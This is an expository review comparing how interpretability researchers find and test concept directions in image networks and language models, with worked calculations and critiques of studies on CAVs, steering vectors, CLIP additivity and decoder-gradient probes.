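Researchers who look for directions in image networks and in language models ask much the same question, but they specify concepts differently, study different parts of the network and use different causal tests. The table shows common practice, and every row has exceptions.

| | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers specify a concept | Pixel masks, or a few dozen example pictures | Pairs of words or sentences that differ in one respect, or texts with and without the concept |
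| Whether single units are special axes | Yes, for units after a ReLU | Yes inside the MLPs, but hardly in the residual stream |
| Position | A unit has a value at every position, and researchers keep the map, flatten it or average it | Each token has its own vector, which reflects only the text up to that token |
| Usual controls | Random pictures, rotated axes, untrained networks | Random labels, random directions, word counts, prompting |
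| Usual causal test | The gradient of a class score, or the accuracy lost after removing units | Adding a direction and reading the text that the model then writes |

Image networks and language models differ in whether their axes are special mostly because of their architectures, not because one processes pictures and the other words. The rotation test used AlexNet units that come after a ReLU, while most known directions in language models lie in the residual stream. Vision transformers also have a residual stream. A fairer comparison would apply the rotation test to MLP units in both a vision transformer and a language model.

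Language researchers can specify concepts more easily because they can change "good" to "bad" in a sentence and leave every other word alone. Photographs of a striped object and a plain one nearly always differ in other ways, so image researchers have to draw or edit pictures to get such clean pairs. A taxi in a photograph also covers dozens of positions, while the word "taxi" takes up one or two tokens.

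### The same calculation under two names

A concept activation vector (CAV) can be computed the same way as a steering vector for film reviews, by subtracting one average activation from another, with only the names and the inputs differing.

Language researchers often subtract pair by pair and then average, but this gives the same vector. For n pairs with activations aₖ and bₖ,

(1/n) Σ (bₖ − aₖ) = mean(b) − mean(a)

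The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the a's and b's are paired. Sentence pairs are useful because they make the two groups alike in everything but the concept, not because of the subtraction.

Concept sensitivity, the quantity behind the TCAV score, is also closely related to steering. It is the slope of the class score with respect to the steering strength α, measured at α = 0. Steering moves α away from 0, so its effect also includes that of any ReLUs that switch on along the way.

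### Whether "three" is the same direction everywhere

A direction learned from one kind of picture may not work for another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this on 46 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for other systems to use. For example, they asked whether the step from "two" to "three" has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They tested ten such changes, including young to old in faces and hands, dog to horse in photographs and sketches, and clean to dirty in kitchens, carpets, rooms and pools.

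For each encoder they proceeded as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of handwritten twos and threes and record the encoder's final vector for each picture.
2. Match each two with a three so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Partners should then be similar in slant and stroke width.
3. Subtract the vector of the two from that of the three in each pair.
4. Leave out one pair, average the other differences to get a direction, and calculate its cosine with the difference that was left out. Do this for every pair and average the cosines.
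5. Average all the differences for digits and calculate the cosine of this direction with each difference for another kind of picture, such as fingers.

Step 4 gives the direction consistency within one kind of picture:

DC = (1/n) Σ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

where Δₖ is the difference for pair k and v₋ₖ is the average of the other differences. Step 5 gives the consistency across kinds.

The baseline replaced the tested pairs with pairs drawn at random from all the pictures for that concept, so a pair might be a finger picture and a digit. A result counted as detectable if it was significantly above this baseline in a one-sided t-test. With m kinds of picture, the significance threshold was 0.05/m².

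Sonthalia and colleagues found a detectable direction within one kind of picture in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Across kinds, the direction carried over in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. The share varied greatly between concepts:

| Change | Carried over to another kind of picture |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% |
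| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Directions may carry over from one kind of image to another when the visual cue stays the same. For example, a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles show age in both faces and hands. Three dots look nothing like the digit 3, so a direction for the number three may not carry over between them.

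The overall figure of 52.2% depends on the choice of concepts. Each encoder had 304 comparisons across kinds, and 278 of them came from the seven changes of state, such as dry to wet. Giving all ten concepts equal weight would raise the figure to 67%. The changes of state also had only 30 pictures per group, and a concept with more kinds of picture had to pass a stricter threshold. The result for dry to wet may therefore partly reflect too little data.

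### What the two percentages measure

The 99.1% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test shows little more than whether the consistency is above zero. A random pair is equally likely in either order, so its cosine with any fixed direction averages zero. Suppose the twos have the average vector (0, 0) and the threes (1, 0). Subtracting a two from a three then gives (1, 0) on average, however much the individual pictures vary, and each difference tends to point slightly that way. Any two groups with different averages will therefore pass if there are enough pictures. The raw pixels of twos and threes also have different averages, so an untrained encoder might pass.

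Matching the pictures adds some consistency even when the groups have no real difference. For example, if we split the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random into two groups of two and match the closest numbers across the groups, both differences have the same sign in two thirds of the cases, and the average cosine is 1/3. With random partners, the average cosine is zero. The effect should be much smaller with dozens of pictures and hundreds of dimensions, and it can't explain a consistency of 0.5. But the baseline doesn't remove it, because it uses unmatched pairs. A better baseline would match two random groups of threes with each other.

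The transfer test is stronger evidence, because a difference between the averages for twos and threes in one kind of picture doesn't by itself make the direction fit another kind. A shared cue could still make it fit. For example, three dots and three spheres both fill more of the picture than two, so a direction for filled area would carry over between them. This explanation doesn't work for fingers and written digits.

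Even a tiny cosine can be statistically significant, such as the 0.03 between the direction for fingers and the differences for dots in one supervised vision transformer. The size of these cosines is hard to judge because the two images in a pair also differ in many other ways, which lowers the consistency even within one kind. Dividing the consistency across kinds by the consistency within the tested kind removes most of this effect and estimates the cosine between the two directions. In the CLIP encoder, the direction for dots had a consistency of 0.29 with the differences for spheres, and the direction for spheres had 0.72, so the estimated cosine between the two directions is 0.29/0.72, or 0.40.

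| Direction for "two to three" | Supervised | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From dots, tested on spheres | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| From fingers, tested on digits | not detectable | not detectable | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| From dots, tested on digits | not detectable | not detectable | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Even a cosine of 0.46 means the directions are 63 degrees apart. In CLIP and SigLIP, the directions for "three" in different kinds of picture are related but not the same.

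These two encoders, trained on captioned pictures, did much better than the supervised one. For the change from two to three, transfer was undetectable in 8 of 12 comparisons for the supervised encoder and in none for CLIP. For the change from clean to dirty, the supervised encoder failed in 11 comparisons and CLIP in one. DINOv3 was trained on a very large collection of uncaptioned pictures. Its directions carried over among dots, fingers and spheres, but never to or from written digits. This suggests that captions help encoders connect things that look different, although the encoders also differ in their training data.

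Encoders with higher consistency within one kind of picture also had higher consistency across kinds, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.89. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as separate directions merging into a general one, without claiming that one causes the other. However, part of the correlation may arise because both measures rise when an encoder's vectors vary less for unrelated reasons, even if the angle between the directions stays the same.

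They also used the direction from one kind of picture to classify pictures of another kind, after estimating the midpoint between the two classes from ten pictures. Encoders with higher consistency across kinds did better for all three plotted concepts, so the measure has some practical meaning.

### Why training produces directions

One explanation points to the last layer. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that predicting the next word with the usual loss function, together with the way gradient descent finds solutions, favours linear concepts. An image classifier has the same kind of output. If a is the averaged activation vector, w the weights of a class and b its constant, then

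log [P(zebra) / P(horse)] = a · (w_zebra − w_horse) + (b_zebra − b_horse)

Training thus pushes the network's activations for zebras and horses apart along a straight line. But a classifier has output weights only for its classes, and "striped" usually isn't one of them. A language model's vocabulary includes "striped", so this explanation covers many more concepts in language models.

CLIP is closer to a language model in this respect. Its training compares each picture's vector with the vectors of captions by a dot product, so any phrase can serve as a class. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the text vectors of phrases such as "has feathers" as concept directions for pictures. It describes each picture by its values along thousands of these directions, which are adjusted to preserve CLIP's predictions. On a set of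 100 classes, a combined accuracy for classes seen and not seen in training fell from 40.8% to 40.3%. This is weak evidence that the directions match their names, because so many directions would preserve most of the information whatever they were called.

A linear last layer doesn't by itself ensure that a network can recognise properties in new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50s to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape, with a linear output for each. They showed the networks only some combinations and tested them on the rest. With three values per property and two combinations for each value, accuracy was near 100% on combinations the networks had seen but often much lower on new ones. For new pairings of handwritten digits and colours, digit recognition fell by about 78%.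 With only one combination per value, training on four times as many pictures didn't close the gap.

More combinations did help, and the activations changed as well:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe trained on all combinations | Structure of the activations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | Partly additive | 60% to 80% |
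| Above 75% | 100% | Mostly additive | Above 90% on most data sets |

"Additive" means that the vector for a red square is close to the sum of the vectors for red and square. In the last row, such sums explained more than 80% of the variation, and the vectors for colours were nearly at right angles to those for shapes. The networks in the middle row show that a probe can read a concept perfectly before the concept has a consistent direction.

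Additive structure makes new combinations easy. Suppose a network has seen red squares, red circles and blue circles. Then

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square

Uselis and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, two combinations per value suffice to recognise all the others if the vectors for different values are independent enough. Large pretrained encoders only partly approach this ideal. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, and accuracy was over 90% on some properties but far lower on others.

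The experiment is good evidence that variety causes additive structure, because the researchers changed the variety themselves. But they measured the structure only in networks trained on simple pictures, and photographs vary in many more ways at once. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later argued the reverse implication in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, that a network must have linear parts at right angles to handle new combinations under standard training. They found partial structure of this kind in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and more of it in models that handled new combinations better. Uselis and Oh also worked on the study of 46 encoders, which means that much of this evidence comes from one group.

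### Adding concepts together in CLIP

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for additive structure in CLIP's text vectors. They computed a vector for "green" by averaging the vectors of phrases such as "green car", "green house" and "green bike", then subtracting the average over all colours and objects. The result, which they call an "ideal word", is again a difference of means.

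Ideal words can work better than ordinary words in a prompt. Given "a photo of a green house", an image generator can produce a greenhouse instead of a green-coloured house, because the word "house" affects how CLIP's text encoder represents "green". When Trager and colleagues instead added together the ideal words for "green" and "house", the generator produced a house painted green.

They also explain when such sums should work. CLIP's training treats the dot product of a text vector and an image vector as a log-probability, up to a constant. If colour and object are independent for a given picture, their probabilities multiply, so their log-probabilities add. If this holds for every picture and the image vectors span the whole space, the text vectors must add too.

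Pictures with two objects break this condition. If a picture shows a red car next to a blue house, half of its objects are red and half are houses. If color and object type were independent, the probability that an object is a red house would be 1/4, but the picture contains no red house.

To label a photograph with a state and an object, such as "melted" and "cheese", CLIP would normally compare it with 28,175 phrases. Using 360 ideal words instead raised accuracy for the full pair from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on a set of shoe pictures it lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. Averaging can also reduce bias. When Trager and colleagues averaged the text vectors for hair colour over "man" and "woman", accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

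These results concern text vectors, so they don't show that CLIP's image vectors add in the same way. Images are harder to test because a photograph contains much more than a state and an object, and many combinations are rare. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) found that image vectors also have additive structure, but only approximately and after allowing for curvature. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and the sum of two such vectors usually doesn't. Their method therefore maps the vectors to a flat space that touches the sphere, adds them there and maps the result back. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes how the method splits image vectors into directions for objects and attributes. According to *Not Only Text*, the method classifies combinations better than adding the vectors directly.

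Sums describe CLIP's text vectors better than its image vectors in scenes with several objects, too. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that adding one vector per object explains 90% or more of the variation for text and 75% to 84% for images. A sum of single-concept vectors can't show which colour belongs to which shape, because "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" contain the same four concepts and so have the same sum. Any such information must lie in the part of the vector that the sum leaves out.

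### Reading pictures through a text decoder

A linear map can connect image vectors with language vectors even when the two models were trained separately. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) compared 14 models of each kind and learned such maps from a small number of matched examples. Larger language models matched better. A linear map turns a fixed step in one space into a fixed step in the other, so a concept with a consistent direction in one space could also have one in the other. The paper measured whether the map retrieves the right words and did not test whether directions match.

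In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and a language model, the decoder, reads them together with a question. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) use the decoder to find directions in the image tokens. They ask, for example, which word best describes the colour of an object, and calculate the gradient, which measures how the score of "yellow" changes as the object's image tokens change. They average this gradient over the object's tokens and a few pictures to get a direction for yellow. TCAV takes the dot product of a gradient with a CAV, whereas this method uses the gradient itself as the direction.

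They compared the direction with others in Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. The reading test offered four colours. Steering succeeded if the model then named the target colour.

| Direction | Pictures per colour | Reads the colour | Steers the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 16 | 49.4% | 19.8% |
| Class averages | 256 | – | 39.8% |
| Linear probe | 16 | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Linear probe | 256 | – | 57.0% |
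| Decoder gradient | 1 | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Decoder gradient | 16 | 72.5% | 83.5% |

The gradient needs no colour labels, because it relies on what the decoder has already learned. But a linear probe can be more accurate. For object names, the probe was right 86.8% of the time, the model itself 82.3% and the gradient 78.7%.

Steering between two class averages uses the difference of means as the direction. This worked less well than a probe for colours, but for object names it succeeded 28% of the time with 256 pictures, compared with 5% for the probe. In Wu and colleagues' test on language models, the difference of means steered better than a probe. Which method works better evidently depends on the concept and the model.

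The gradient has a built-in advantage in steering because, for a small step, no other direction changes the answer faster. De Senneville and colleagues reduced this advantage by asking a different question in the test. They also checked for side effects at steering strengths where each method succeeded 40% of the time. For yes-or-no attributes, the gradient changed the name the model gave the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the probe.

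The direction that changes the answer can differ from the one in which real colours move the image tokens. Suppose yellow objects differ from others along (1, 0), and the decoder's score for "yellow" is unit 1 + 3 × (unit 2). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises the score by 1, while a step of the same length along the gradient, (0.32, 0.95), raises it by 3.2. The gradient steers better, although yellow objects never move the activations that way. De Senneville and colleagues note that their directions also make it easy to alter pixels so that the model misreads a picture, which fits this concern.

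The decoder is also far from linear. When any word could be the answer, the linear approximation matched the model's first choice only 28% to 38% of the time.

### Prompts that change the picture's activations

In an ordinary image encoder, the same picture always produces the same vectors. In a vision-language model, the vectors at the picture's positions can depend on the question if the question comes before the picture. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studied such cases in Qwen 2.5 VL.

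Researchers gave a model the same picture of a red heart and a green triangle with two questions, one about red shapes and one about blue shapes. The heart is relevant only to the question about red shapes. They subtracted the heart's activations for the blue question from those for the red question, then averaged the differences over many pictures to get a steering vector for "relevant to the question". Because only the question changes within each pair, the comparison is as clean as one between sentences that differ in a single word.

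If the picture contains one green shape and the question is how many green shapes there are, adding this vector to the representation of a blue cross can change the answer from one to two. These edits succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Most vectors also worked for other types of question, and vectors from drawn shapes worked on photographs. Random vectors of the same length did worse. At high strengths, random vectors could turn "one" into "zero" or "yes" into "no", presumably by destroying the object's representation. Song and colleagues therefore used only strengths below that point.

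The question also affected how strongly the activations represented a property. Song and colleagues computed a vector for each colour and shape by subtracting the average activations for all objects from the average for objects with that property. A prompt to focus on shape increased the activations along the shape's vector but hardly along the colour's, and a prompt to focus on colour did the opposite.

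They tested whether later changes to the object's activations matter by holding those activations fixed from a given layer onwards. The model then preferred the right answer less strongly. This stops every later change at those positions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening colour or shape. But the earlier results already mean that a CAV in such a model may depend on the prompt. Lee and colleagues' rule is that a claim about a direction should name the model, the location, the concept and the inputs, and here it would also have to name the question.

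### Agreement, disagreement and method

Researchers in both fields agree that the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for changing it, and that some concepts don't fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues collected counterexamples, including one from the image encoder DINOv2, where closeness to central points describes handwritten digits better than a direction does.

Researchers have found that language models represent days and months in circles, but similar results for image networks are rare. This apparent difference may be due to method, because image researchers usually compare two values, such as two and three, and any two points lie on a straight line. The circle for weekdays appeared only because the researchers looked at all seven. Hue and the angle of an object would be natural tests, since they also return to their starting point. De Senneville and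 colleagues followed pictures that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and report that the path is a straight line when projected onto the plane of yellow and red. This doesn't rule out a curve, because the path could still bend in another dimension.

Language models also seem to have more general directions than image encoders, but this comparison is uneven too. "Old coin" and "old building" share the word "old", which gives a language model a common signal that photographs of the two objects lack. A fairer test would express the same concept without shared words, as in "3", "a trio" and "drei". The comparison also involves different layers, since Sonthalia and colleagues tested only the encoders' final vectors, while language models often have their clearest directions in their middle layers.

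Causal evidence is stronger for language models partly because researchers can observe more of what steering does. Researchers can tell from steered text whether the model changed the topic, lost fluency or failed to follow the instruction, while an image classifier returns only class scores. Vision-language models remove this difference, because researchers can steer the image tokens and then ask the model about several properties of the same object.

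CLIP's advantage over DINOv3 is harder to attribute to the test method, since both were tested in the same way on the same pictures. Captions can use the word "three" for both a written digit and three fingers, while pictures alone contain little that would lead an encoder to connect them. Training two otherwise identical encoders on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, would show how much of the difference comes from the captions.
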